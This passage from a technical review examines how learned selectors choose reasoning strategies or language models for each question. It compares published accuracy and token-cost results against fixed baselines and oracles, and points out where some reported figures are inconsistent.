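EPIC, the system of Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, uses a single label with a much larger pool. It has 81 methods, all built on one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. One is a plain chain of thought. Sixty are versions of best-of-N, which samples between 2 and 16 answers and selects one by majority vote or by the scores of a second model. The remaining 20 search over partial solutions. The label is the method with the highest utility,

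u = λa + (1 − λ)(1 − c),

where a is the share of runs that were correct and c is the method's token use on a scale from 0 to 1. Here a higher λ puts more weight on accuracy. A small network then places each question in a 64-dimensional space where every method also has a position. Training pulls a question towards its labelled method and away from the others, and a new question goes to the method it matches most closely.

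With 81 similar methods, a single label ignores most of the record. EPIC recovers some of the lost information from methods that differ only in the number of samples, N. Suppose each sample gives the right answer with probability p₁ and wrong answer k with probability pₖ. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the right answer is the most likely one, a majority vote picks it with probability of at least

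1 − Σₖ exp(−N(√p₁ − √pₖ)²).

If some wrong answer k is more likely than the right one (pₖ > p₁), a majority vote over N samples is right with probability at most exp(−N(√pₖ − √p₁)²), which falls towards zero as N grows. More samples therefore help when the right answer is the most likely one and hurt when a wrong answer is more likely. During training, EPIC takes two methods that differ only in N and pushes the ratio of their match scores for a question towards the ratio of their bounds.

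The bounds are loose. If the right answer has a probability of 60% and two wrong answers have 20% each, the formula guarantees only a 64% chance that a vote over 16 samples is correct, while the true figure is above 90%. For four samples, the bound is negative and so gives no information.

On the 500 problems of MATH500, EPIC scored 89.4% with 6,922 tokens per question. Best-of-16, the best fixed method listed, scored 86.8% with 10,036 tokens. An oracle that always chose a successful method when one existed would have scored 91.2%. EPIC therefore closes 59% of the gap between Best-of-16 and the oracle, far more than DyPlan does. An ordinary classifier trained on the same labels scored 87.8%.

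Accuracy differences of two points may be due to chance. When λ is zero, the labels depend only on cost, so training does not reward accuracy. The ordinary classifier trained this way still scored 85.2% with 607 tokens, two points above plain chain of thought at 620 tokens. EPIC's lead of 2.6 points is only 13 problems. Some token counts also look wrong. Nguyen and colleagues report 1,752 tokens for picking one of the 81 methods at random, but their averages for the individual methods imply more than 4,000.

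### Targets spread over the pool

PRISM, which Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe in *Plan Before Solving*, replaces the single label with a share for each strategy. Its four strategies for mathematics problems are reasoning in prose, writing code, mixing reasoning with tool calls, and combining several solutions. Each strategy gets a score on each training problem, which is a weighted sum of its correctness, the quality of its steps and its efficiency. A softmax, a formula that turns any set of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, gives the target:

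y(s, x) = exp(score(s, x) / 0.5) / Σₛ′ exp(score(s′, x) / 0.5).

Two strategies that both succeed get similar shares, so no tie-break is needed. But the shares depend only on the differences between scores. A problem that all four strategies solve therefore has the same target as one that all four fail, if the strategies' quality and efficiency scores are the same on both problems.

A model with about 1.5 billion parameters learns from roughly 13,000 problems to predict each strategy's share. When one strategy's predicted share is high and clearly ahead, PRISM runs only that strategy. If the top two are close, it runs both, and if no share is high, it runs all four and takes a majority vote. The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved with a single final answer.

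| Benchmark | Chain of thought | Best fixed strategy | PRISM, top strategy only | PRISM, one or two strategies | Full PRISM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 78.1 | 84.8 (code) | 76.0 | 75.8 | 86.7 |
| MATH500 | 21.2 | 41.4 (tool calls) | 28.6 | 32.2 | 46.2 |

When PRISM had to pick one strategy, it scored 8.8 points below the best fixed strategy on GSM8K and 12.8 points below it on MATH500. The full system beat the best fixed strategy on both, but it could run all four strategies and vote. These results support combining answers and suggest that the trained selector is poor at choosing a single strategy.

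Qi and colleagues report that PRISM gains an average of 0.9, 2.9 and 7.6 points over the best single strategy for their three models. These figures match its gains over the tool-calling strategy on a more lenient measure, which counts a problem as solved if any of five answers is right. For two of the models, chain of thought did better than tool calling on that measure, and PRISM's gains over chain of thought are 0.7 and 5.7 points.

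With single answers, the gains are larger, at 8.8, 3.8 and 9.1 points. The 9.1-point gain, for Llama-3-8B, depends on one benchmark, ASDiv, where the code strategy scored 13.5%. That looks like a scoring failure, because the same strategy scored 72.4% on SVAMP, another set of simple word problems. Without ASDiv, code averages 38.4% and PRISM 37.2%. Qi and colleagues also say that the highest predicted share on MATH500 is mostly between 0 and 0.2, which can't be right as described, because the highest of four shares that add up to 1 is at least 0.25.

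*Route-and-Generate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trains the selector and the answering model together. The model can answer directly, with a short chain of thought, with code, or with a long chain of thought. For each training question q, the selector divides a fixed number of attempts among these four formats. Wrong answers get a reward of 0. The shortest correct answer gets a reward of 1, and longer correct answers get less, down to a set minimum. The average reward for each format f is r̂(q, f).

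The new target should favour formats with high rewards without moving too far from a reference distribution g_ref, such as equal shares for all formats. Nguyen and colleagues express this as maximising the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The problem has an exact solution:

g\*(f | q) = g_ref(f | q) × exp(r̂(q, f) / β) / Z(q),

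where Z(q) is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose the reference gives each format 25%, and the average rewards are 0 for direct answering, 0.9 for the short chain of thought, 0.5 for code and 0.6 for the long chain. With β at 0.5, the target shares are about 8%, 46%, 21% and 25%. With β at 0.1, the short chain of thought gets 94%. Training starts with a large β, so that the selector keeps trying every format, and lowers it over time.

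This target handles both awkward cases from the four-question example. If every format succeeds, shorter answers get higher rewards, so the target favours the formats that produce them. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are zero and the target equals the reference, so the question doesn't need a label and doesn't have to be removed.

The selector is used only during training. Afterwards the model names a format at the start of its reply and continues in that format, so the finished system is a trained form of self-selection. Nguyen and colleagues compare it with the same model trained with rewards for accuracy using GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The GRPO-trained model used the long chain of thought almost every time, so it is close to a fixed choice of format. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter version.

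| Benchmark | GRPO accuracy | Route-and-Generate accuracy | GRPO tokens | Route-and-Generate tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 77.9% | 77.4% | 1,232 | 1,106 |
| GSM8K | 92.3% | 92.4% | 445 | 347 |
| CommonsenseQA | 84.3% | 84.4% | 276 | 10 |

Accuracy hardly changes, and token use falls by between 10% (on MATH) and 96% (on CommonsenseQA). The model averages ten tokens on CommonsenseQA, which means it almost always answers those questions directly. A simple rule to answer everyday-knowledge questions directly might do just as well, but the comparison doesn't include a model restricted to one format.

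### A success probability for each option

Route-To-Reason estimates a separate probability of success for each of its 24 pairs of a model and a strategy. Pan and colleagues compare it with always using QwQ-32B, the best single model in the pool, which was trained to reason at length. OlympiadBench consists of olympiad-level science problems.

| Selector | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | OlympiadBench | Mean | Tokens |
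| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always QwQ-32B | 94.4% | 95.6% | 71.8% | 48.5% | 80.0% | 2,745 |
| Route-To-Reason | 95.2% | 92.9% | 82.5% | 45.5% | 82.5% | 1,091 |

The gain in accuracy comes almost entirely from MMLU. On MATH and OlympiadBench, the selector scored about three points lower than QwQ-32B. The 60% cut in tokens applies to all four benchmarks.

The 80.0% is the score of the best model, so a fixed pairing of QwQ-32B with some other strategy might score higher. In a separate test, Pan and colleagues found that choosing only among strategies for QwQ-32B was slightly more accurate than choosing among all model-strategy pairs. Having several models in the pool therefore seems to save tokens more than it adds accuracy. The same method can switch one model's built-in reasoning on or off for each question. With Qwen3-4B, it scored 83.8% with 1,321 tokens, against 82.4%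 with 3,113 tokens when reasoning was always on.

HM-Router is a similar system for agents, which Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) introduce in *HM-Router*. It chooses a model together with a harness. Their data cover 73 models, 25 harnesses and 12 public benchmarks, but only 293 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Keeping a separate record for every pair would need far more runs, so HM-Router gives each model and each harness its own list of numbers, which all the pairs that include it share. Leaving out some scaling, the score for question q, model m and harness h is

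S(q, m, h) = b + S_M(q, m) + S_H(q, h) + Σₖ wₖ q̃ₖ uₘ,ₖ uₕ,ₖ.

The constant b is the same for every pair, S_M measures how well the model suits the question, and S_H does the same for the harness. The final sum adds products of the numbers that describe the question, the model and the harness, weighted by the learned wₖ. It captures how well a particular model works with a particular harness. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the harness OpenClaw did 18.4 points better than expected from the separate records of the model and the harness, while DeepSeek-V4 Flash in the same harness did 27.4 points worse. Without this sum, HM-Router's average score drops from 73.9 to 68.5.

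A standard function converts S into a probability of success. HM-Router chooses the pair for which this probability minus λ times the pair's average cost in training is highest, so a pair's cost estimate is the same for every question.

Chen and colleagues report scores as a percentage of the oracle's accuracy, so a selector that solves 40% of tasks when the oracle solves 80% scores 50. On this scale, HM-Router leads the strongest other trained selector by 7.3 points, 73.9 to 66.7. The best fixed pair isn't part of that comparison. It appears in a second one, on the six benchmarks with cost data:

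| Selector | At most $0.75 per task | At most $2 | At most $5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best fixed pair | 46.3 | 60.2 | 66.9 |
| Strongest other trained selector | 53.6 | 60.7 | 62.2 |
| HM-Router | 58.9 | 69.2 | 70.9 |

With a budget of up to $5 per task, every trained selector except HM-Router did worse than using the best fixed pair for every task, a problem that also affects model routers. HM-Router beat the best fixed pair by 12.6 points with the smallest budget and 4.0 with the largest, so selection helps most when the budget is small. Each benchmark has its own trained scorer, which makes selection easier than it would be on a real stream of mixed tasks.

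### New kinds of question, new options and new solvers

Three of these systems have results on question sets that were absent from training, along with a fixed baseline. Their gains over the best fixed method were smaller there:

| System | Familiar questions: fixed, selector | Gain | New questions: fixed, selector | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DOTS with GPT-4o-mini | 63.0%, 66.5% | 3.5 | 73.7%, 75.4% | 1.7 |
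| DOTS with Llama-3-70B | 56.6%, 58.5% | 1.9 | 69.0%, 70.0% | 1.0 |
| EPIC | 86.8%, 89.4% | 2.6 | 94.3%, 95.0% | 0.7 |
| Route-To-Reason | 80.0%, 82.5% | 2.5 | 93.7%, 94.2% | 0.5 |

Some of the decline occurs because scores near 95% leave little room for improvement. The tests also differ in how new the questions are to the selector. EPIC's test moved from competition mathematics to the school mathematics of GSM8K. Route-To-Reason's test moved to multiple-choice questions about science and everyday physics, on which the method used 72% fewer tokens than QwQ-32B.

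DOTS had the widest test, covering generated mathematics problems, exam questions, yes-or-no questions that need unstated steps, and questions about passages of text. Yue and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B to do both the planning and the solving. On the new tasks it averaged 53.0%, against 50.2% for the same model trained on ordinary worked solutions. The gain came from mathematics, where it scored 55.3% against 39.6%. On the yes-or-no questions and the text passages, it did worse than the original model using plain chain of thought.

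DyPlan and PRISM offer less evidence about unfamiliar kinds of question. In DyPlan, Parekh and colleagues trained one model on a mixture of three datasets and tested it on the same three. PRISM used only mathematics benchmarks. Route-and-Generate learned from mathematics and everyday-knowledge questions, and its test set included BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. On that collection, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 64.0%, 2.3 points below the model trained by GRPO, but used 36% fewer tokens. The 3-billion-parameter version scored 2.5 points above its GRPO counterpart.

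Chen and colleagues ran the hardest version of this test, leaving three benchmarks out of HM-Router's training entirely. HM-Router averaged 49.4 on the three, compared with about 71 when it was trained on questions from each of them and about 29 for a random choice. It therefore kept roughly half of its advantage over chance. The best of the other trained selectors averaged 32.9.

Adding an option to the pool is hardest for selectors trained on one label per question, the best option, because the new option may be better than the labeled one. Selectors that estimate a separate success probability for each option avoid this problem, since the old estimates remain valid. Nguyen and colleagues argue that EPIC can add a method by adding one position to its space, without retraining the rest. They don't test this, and learning the new position would still require recorded runs of the method.

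A more direct test of HM-Router's shared descriptions deleted the records of the strongest pairs but still let the selector choose them. With 90% of the pairs' records gone, HM-Router scored 49.3. It scored 33.5 when it could choose only pairs with records, and even a perfect selector limited to those pairs would have scored 42.2. But with half the records gone, averaging the success rates of each model and harness scored slightly higher than HM-Router, 52.9 against 52.1.

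Changing the solver is a bigger problem, because the record describes what one model can do. The DOTS planner for GPT-4o-mini chose programs for 10% of algebra problems and 57% of number theory problems. The planner for Llama-3-70B, which is better with programs than with prose on this benchmark, chose them for 23% and 68%. Qi and colleagues tested PRISM on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, but compared all of them with the 7-billion-parameter model using chain of thought, so we can't separate the effect of PRISM from the effect of model size.

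Most of these systems also chose strategies for small or older models. The gains may not carry over to current models, because the choice between direct answering and chain of thought matters less for models that reason by default. However, keeping a record up to date could take fairly few new runs. If 5,000 runs are enough for Route-To-Reason's six models, replacing one model would take about 830.

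## Routing among models and the accuracy at which routers level off

Most research on selectors is about choosing among models rather than strategies. Both kinds of selector use records of how each option did on training questions to predict which option suits a new one. The prices of models can differ 20-fold or more, so many model routers aim mainly to save money. Researchers have also compared many more methods under the same conditions for models than for strategies, and the best model routers reach nearly the same accuracy as one another, well below the oracle's.

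### From two models to many

Early model routers often chose between a cheap model and an expensive one by predicting whether the cheap one would answer well enough. Hybrid LLM (2024) predicts how difficult a question is, while RouteLLM (2024) learns from preference data, which record which of two models' answers people preferred. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both in *LLMRouterBench*. In their version of RouteLLM, a small network estimates the probability that people would prefer the expensive model's answer, and the router uses that model if the estimate is above 50%. Raising the threshold saves money by sending fewer questions to the expensive model.

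Nearest-neighbour routing works for any number of models and is the standard simple method:

1. Run every model in the pool on a set of training questions, and record whether each answer was right and what it cost.
2. Use an embedding model to turn each training question into a list of numbers.
3. When a new question arrives, embed it too, and find the k training questions with the most similar lists, for example k = 100.
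4. For each model, average its accuracy and its cost over those k neighbours.
5. Choose the model with the highest average accuracy minus λ times its average cost.

Suppose a small model solved 70 of the 100 neighbours at 1 cent per answer, and a large model solved 80 at 10 cents. If the operator requires at least half a point of accuracy for each extra cent, the small model scores 70 − 0.5 × 1 = 69.5 and the large one 80 − 0.5 × 10 = 75, so the router picks the large model. If the operator requires two points per cent, the scores are 68 and 60, and the router picks the small one.

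The method has no network to train, and an operator can add a model by running it on the training questions. The main setting is k, the number of neighbours. A small k makes the averages noisy, while a very large k brings them close to each model's overall average, so the router chooses the same model for every question. Clustering methods work similarly. Avengers, which Li and colleagues also tested, sorts the training questions into 64 groups and sends each new question to the model that did best in that question's group.

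### Twenty-one methods with nearly the same accuracy

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, combining them with up to six embedding models. The methods include nearest neighbours, clustering, networks that predict each model's chance of success, and rankings built from pairwise comparisons. Nine-by-30k, a benchmark they built, has nine models and about 31,000 questions.

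| Benchmark | Models in pool | Best method | Nearest neighbours | Gap from best method to oracle | Hard questions, share of all | Hard questions, share of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RouterBench | 11 | 80.39% | 80.39% | 11 points | 13.2% | 64.1% |
| Nine-by-30k | 9 | 68.38% | 68.36% | 14 points | 14.0% | 64.8% |
| EmbedLLM | 112 | 67.51% | 67.16% | 30 points | 43.2% | 80.7% |
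| R2-Bench | 10 | 82.12% | 82.08% | 13 points | 16.0% | 68.0% |
| CARROT/SPROUT | 13 | 86.85% | 86.78% | 11 points | 8.5% | 53.3% |

The five best methods were 0.22 points apart on average, and Lu and colleagues found no significant difference between any of the top-five pairs they could test. The best combination of method and embedding model was still 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle, depending on the benchmark. Nearest neighbours came first or second on four of the five benchmarks. The paper's text puts it in the top two on all five, but on Nine-by-30k it was third, 0.02 points behind second place. Changing the embedding model moved a method's score by less than a point on average. Adding a cost penalty didn't separate the leading methods either.

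Li and colleagues found much the same with a different pool, 20 open models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters on 15 datasets. The best single model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 68.01%, the best router (Avengers) 71.94% and the oracle 91.64%. Avengers therefore closed 3.9 of the 23.6 points between Qwen3-8B and the oracle, or 17%. Some of that gap is luck, since at least one of 20 models will often guess a multiple-choice answer correctly. Choosing the best model for each dataset, rather than for each question, would have scored 73.10%, more than any of the five routers in the comparison. One of them, RouterDC, scored 61.33%, well below Qwen3-8B alone.

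These benchmarks mostly count answers as right or wrong, which could hide differences that users would notice. In *RouteJudge* (Lai, Hu and Ye, 2026), several routers recommend models for a user's question. The user sees answers from the two most recommended models, without the models' names, and picks the better one. The routers that recommended the preferred model get credit. In June 2026, *RouteJudge* had 109 votes to compare 19 routers, too few to rank them.

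### What the routers learn

Lu and colleagues argue that router accuracy levels off because routers learn which models are strong in general but little about which models will solve a particular question.

The evidence comes mostly from hard questions, defined as those that only a few models solve: at most three in the smaller pools, and at most 33 in the pool of 112. (The shares in the table must leave out questions that no model solves, because 27% of the Nine-by-30k test questions are solved by fewer than three models.) The routers chose a model that failed on 52% to 66% of the hard questions and on 5% to 11% of the others. Hard questions therefore account for 53% to 81% of the gap to the oracle, although they make up at most 16% of the questions in four of the five benchmarks.

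The routers hardly changed their choices for these questions. They sent most of the questions to the models with the best overall averages, although the models that solved them were spread much more evenly over the pool. On the hard questions of Nine-by-30k, nearest neighbours picked a model that solved the question 34% of the time. At most three of the nine models solve each hard question, so a random pick would succeed up to 33% of the time.

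A second measure leads to the same conclusion. It pairs a model that solved a question with one that failed it, and counts how often the router scored the first model higher. Guessing would be right for 50% of these pairs. On Nine-by-30k, nearest neighbours was right for 66.5% and the trained methods for 63.7% to 66.7%.

Two routers can choose different models for many questions and still have almost the same accuracy. On CARROT/SPROUT, a pair could disagree on as many as 70% of the questions. Typically only 10% to 23% of these disagreements, depending on the benchmark, changed whether the answer was right, and the wins and losses nearly cancelled out. In the rest, both choices were right or both were wrong.

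A lack of training data could also cause the plateau, so Lu and colleagues built a larger version of their benchmark with 302,371 training questions, 13 times as many as the original. They also tried an embedding model three times as large, and trained the embedding model together with the router instead of keeping it fixed. The table gives the average accuracy of eight trained methods on the same 5,000 test questions.

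| Change | Average accuracy | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.14% | |
| Larger embedding model | 68.27% | 0.13 points |
| More data | 68.61% | 0.47 points |
| Embedding model trained with the router | 68.56% | 0.42 points |
| All three | 69.38% | 1.24 points |

After all three changes, the average was still 13.3 points below the oracle. Nearest neighbours also reached 69.38% with the extra data and the larger embedding model, but without training.

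This suggests that the limit comes mostly from the question itself. If the wording doesn't show which model will succeed, the router is right to choose the model with the best average, and more data will only confirm that choice. Lu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and suggest giving the router some evidence from an actual attempt, such as the first part of a model's answer. They didn't test this, and it would require extra computation for every question.

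### Kinds of question missing from training

In all these tests, the training and test questions come from the same datasets. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, found that with a standard embedding model, about 96% of a question's 100 nearest neighbours came from its own dataset on RouterBench, and 97% on SPROUT. The nearest-neighbour router was in effect recognising the dataset, and looking up the best model for each dataset did about as well.

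They then held out one dataset at a time from the training questions and tested on it. Each score is accuracy minus λ times cost, averaged over 13 values of λ.

| Selector | RouterBench | SPROUT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best single model | 0.662 | 0.758 |
| Nearest neighbours, standard embedding | 0.662 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbours, hidden states | 0.701 | 0.773 |
| Weighted datasets, standard embedding | 0.701 | 0.760 |
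| Weighted datasets, hidden states | 0.716 | 0.777 |

With the standard embedding, nearest-neighbour routing did no better than always using the best single model. Around 80% of the neighbours came from one other dataset, typically one with a similar topic or format, but that dataset's results were rarely the best predictor of which models would do well.

Torti and colleagues improved the scores in two ways. The first, "weighted datasets", estimates how much a question resembles each training dataset and averages the models' results with those weights, so a single misleading dataset has less influence. The second uses hidden states, the numbers a language model computes internally as it reads a question. The router reads them from a middle layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, which requires part of a model call but generates no text. Neighbours found this way more often have the same answer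 format as the new question, though Torti and colleagues say this doesn't fully explain the gain. They picked the layer after exploring RouterBench, so SPROUT is the fairer test. On SPROUT, the best combination beat the best single model by about two points.

Predictions of question difficulty have the same problem. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* measures how closely the order of questions by predicted difficulty matches their order by true difficulty, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. A predictor that also read hidden states scored 0.59 when its training data covered all eight categories of question, and 0.12 on categories missing from training. Ten times as much training data didn't improve how it ordered questions within an unfamiliar dataset.

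### Six commercial routers against a random mix

The simplest baseline for a router meant to save money is to send questions at random to an expensive model or a cheap one, in proportions that match the router's cost. An operator can meet any budget between the two models' costs by changing the proportions. A router that learns anything useful from the question should do better. RouterBench introduced this baseline in 2024 and found that none of its learned routers beat it.

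*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* repeats the test on six commercial routers. In late August 2026, a team at the company Fastino Labs sent them 800 questions on subjects such as code, mathematics, office work and tool use. The team recorded which model each router chose, then generated and graded the answers itself so that the same prices applied to every router. The random mix used Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, the most accurate of the 26 models tested. Gemini 3.7 Flash was 1.6 points less accurate but cost 96% less.

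All 14 router settings scored lower than the mix at the same cost, by 1.0 to 10.5 points. Only one, a setting of vLLM Semantic Router, was within the margin of error. The table gives each router's best setting, and the last column compares it with a mix of two slightly older models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Router | Cost per 1,000 questions | Accuracy | Models used | Difference from Gemini–Claude mix | Difference from GPT-5.6 mix |
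| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| vLLM Semantic Router | $69 | 80.9% | 6 | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| Nadir, two tiers | $120 | 81.1% | 2 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| OpenRouter auto-beta, highest cost band | $57 | 79.8% | 10 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Azure Model Router, quality setting | $52 | 79.3% | 10 | −2.2 | −1.3 |
| Not Diamond, quality setting | $27 | 77.2% | 5 | −4.1 | −1.6 |
| Orca, adaptive | $29 | 71.0% | 96 | −10.5 | −8.0 |

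Gemini 3.7 Flash had come out less than two weeks earlier, and some routers didn't offer it yet. When the team compared each router only with a mix of models that the router could have used, five of the 14 settings were within the margin of error of the mix and the other nine were still worse.

The test also put the routers at a disadvantage in other ways. OpenRouter picks the models its users call most often for a type of task rather than predicting quality, and vLLM Semantic Router has no setting for saving money. The routers saw only the text of each question, without descriptions of the tools, and the team ran each model once per question. Still, an operator who had tested the models could have used Gemini 3.7 Flash for every question and scored about 81% for roughly $6 per 1,000 questions, about as accurate as the best router setting at a twentieth of its price.

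The team attributes the levelling off largely to the pools of models. A router with many models has more ways to choose wrongly, and few of the models are worth their price. Even when routing used perfect information about each question's difficulty, a pool of two models came within one point of the best pool of any size. The models also didn't specialise much. Adding as many as eight measures of specialisation to a formula with one ability score per model and one difficulty score per question only slightly improved its predictions of which model solves which question.

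### Why the hardest questions get the cheap model

That formula is the Rasch model, which comes from the theory of educational testing. It gives the probability that a model with ability θ solves a question of difficulty d as

P(correct) = σ(θ − d), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance. Sending a question to a strong model with ability θ₁ instead of a weak one with ability θ₂ therefore raises the chance of a right answer by

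σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d).

This gain is largest when d is halfway between the two abilities, and it falls towards zero for very easy and very hard questions. The next table gives the gain for abilities of 2 and 0.

| Difficulty d | Weak model | Strong model | Gain from the strong model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 88% | 98% | 10 points |
| 0 | 50% | 88% | 38 points |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
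| 2 | 12% | 50% | 38 points |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 10 points |

A router with a limited budget should therefore use the strong model for questions around d = 1. The question at d = 4 gains no more from the strong model than the easy one at d = −2. This explains why, with Claude Opus 5 as the strong model and the much weaker gpt-oss-20b as the other, giving the strong model the second-hardest fifth of the questions beat giving it the hardest fifth by 6.3 points.

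Prices encourage the same pattern, because operators pay by the token and harder questions tend to have longer answers. Giving Opus the fifth of the questions with the shortest answers cost 1.5% as much as giving it the hardest fifth, and accuracy was only 1.6 points lower, at 59.5%. A router that aims for the most correct answers per dollar can therefore learn to use the strong model where it is cheap to run, even on questions the cheap model could often answer. Five of the 14 commercial settings sent questions with longer expected answers to cheaper models.

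*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* treats this neglect as a flaw in how researchers score routers. It proposes rewarding a router for sending the hardest questions to the stronger model, whether or not that model succeeds, and charging each model's average price instead of the actual price of each answer. The first proposal is a judgment about what users want, and the paper presents it as optional. If only right answers count, a router should send questions that neither model can solve to the cheaper one. Users might still prefer the stronger model's failed attempt because it may be partly right, but right-or-wrong scoring gives no credit for partly right answers.

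The team also built its own router for the same pair of models, using the difficulty predictor described above. At budgets of $10, $20 and $40 per 1,000 questions, it scored 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7 points below the random mix, all within or at the edge of the margin of error. The company reported this result although it might have gained from showing a better router. A router that knew the true difficulty of every question would have scored within 0.2 points of the mix. The two models are so close in accuracy that knowing a question's difficulty helps little in choosing between them.

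### Pools where routing paid off

Li and colleagues' second pool gives the best evidence for routing. It covers 13 larger models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, tested on ten datasets. GPT-5 was the best single model at 65.96%, and the oracle reached 85.66%. The table compares three routers with a random mix of GPT-5 and the cheap Qwen3-235B, the best pair for such a mix in this pool. The mix's accuracy is calculated from the two models' recorded results. Avengers-Pro is a version of the clustering method with an adjustable cost penalty.

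| Selector | Accuracy | Cost of the test | Random mix at the same cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always Qwen3-235B | 55.7% | $7 | |
| Avengers-Pro, low-cost setting | 60.4% | $14 | 56.4% |
| Hybrid LLM | 57.6% | $19 | 56.7% |
| Avengers-Pro, middle setting | 66.2% | $87 | 62.7% |
| RouteLLM | 67.7% | $111 | 64.7% |
| Avengers-Pro, high-accuracy setting | 68.6% | $124 | 65.8% |
| Always GPT-5 | 66.0% | $126 | |

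Avengers-Pro beat the mix by three to four points at each of these settings. At its best, it matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost, or scored 2.6 points higher at about the same cost. The 2.6-point gain is 13% of the gap between GPT-5 and the oracle.

Avengers-Pro's extra accuracy over GPT-5 came from three of the ten datasets. It was 18.5 points ahead on SWE-Bench, which consists of real software issues, 9.1 points ahead on the short factual questions of SimpleQA, and 6.0 points ahead on the open-ended requests of ArenaHard. On the other seven it was slightly behind. SWE-Bench alone accounts for about 70% of the average gain. GPT-5 solved only 16.7% of the issues in this setup, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 35.3%, so the router gained a lot by sending software issues to other models. A table listing the best model for each dataset would have scored 69.2%, slightly more than the router.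 Operators whose questions fall into a few clear types may get most of the benefit of routing from such a table.

OpenRouter's commercial router, which chose from its own list of models, larger than this pool, scored about 16 points below GPT-5 on the nine datasets where it ran, even though GPT-5 was on its list.

The results of Lu and colleagues also show that the gain from routing depends heavily on the pool of models. In EmbedLLM's pool of 112 models, the oracle was 37.2 points above the best single model, and the best router gained 7.8 of those points. Routing seems to have gained much less on RouterBench. TagRouter and IRT-Router scored exactly 80.27% there with most of the embedding models, as they would if they chose the same language model for every question. If that is the best single model's score, the best method, at 80.39%, closed about 1% of the gap between that model and the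 oracle.

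## What the gap to a perfect selector measures

The best model routers score 10 to 30 points below the oracle, but a better selector couldn't gain all of those points. The oracle chooses after seeing every answer, so its score includes lucky answers that no selector could have predicted and points from grading mistakes.

### Several chances at one question

Suppose ten options each solve a question 10% of the time, independently of one another. All ten fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 34.9%, so at least one succeeds 65.1% of the time. A selector has to commit to one option before any runs, so it will be right 10% of the time whichever it picks. Better selection can't close any of this 55.1-point gap.

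Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, turns this into three quantities. The union is the probability that at least one option solves the question. The best single commitment is the success rate of the option most likely to solve it. The premium is the difference between them. If pₘ is the probability that option m solves the question, and the options succeed or fail independently, then

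union = 1 − Πₘ (1 − pₘ)

best single commitment = maxₘ pₘ

premium = union − best single commitment.

The premium also equals the probability that the best option fails times the probability that at least one other option succeeds. It is therefore zero when the best option always succeeds or the others never do.

| Success rates on one question | Union | Best single commitment | Premium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
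| Ten options at 10% | 65.1% | 10% | 55.1 points |
| Two options at 50% | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| One option at 90%, nine at 0% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| One option at 100%, nine at 50% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

If the options don't succeed independently, their success rates alone don't determine the union. Two options that each solve 50% of questions have a union of 50% if they always succeed together and 100% if they never do.

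Chen estimated the three quantities using 30 saved answers per question from each of 11 open models. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, each with four answer options.

| Benchmark | Questions | Best single commitment | Union | Premium | Questions with a premium above zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 500 | 98.98% | 99.35% | 0.37 points | 13 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 87.71% | 91.26% | 3.54 points | 113 |
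| GPQA | 198 | 82.69% | 87.79% | 5.10 points | 73 |

Among questions with a premium, the premium averages about 14 to 16 points on all three benchmarks. GPQA has the highest overall premium because a larger share of its questions have uncertain outcomes. The calculation assumes independence, but when Chen paired the models' saved answers in stored order, the union was within 0.3 points of the calculated value.

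The premium accounts for only a small part of the gap on GSM8K. The best single model solved 96.3% of the questions. A selector given every model's success rate on every question would add about 2.7 points, and the premium adds another 0.4.

Experiments that run each option only once can't separate the oracle's lucky successes from those of a reliable option. With one run, every estimated success rate is either 0% or 100%, so the calculated premium is always zero.

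Even the best single commitment can include luck. Chen's models ran at a low temperature, which makes a model give nearly the same answer each time. A model that doesn't know the answer to a GPQA question may pick the same letter in all 30 runs, and if that letter is right, its measured success rate is 100%. If 11 models each settled on a letter at random, at least one would be right 96% of the time. At least one model was right in all 30 runs on 117 of the 198 questions. Many of these answers probably reflect knowledge, but the success rates don't show how many.

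### What repeated runs remove

Lu and colleagues tested whether lucky single runs explain the gap between their routers and the oracle. They had nine models answer the same 5,000 questions ten times each, and counted a model as solving a question if most of its answers were right. The oracle's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.7%, so about 93% of its 14-point lead over the best router remained.

This is consistent with the ten-option example, where majority voting would count none of the options as solving the question and the oracle would lose all its lucky successes. The small drop suggests that such questions are uncommon when the pool consists of nine quite different models. The premium is similarly small in Chen's GSM8K figures, at about 12% of the gap between the best single model and the union.

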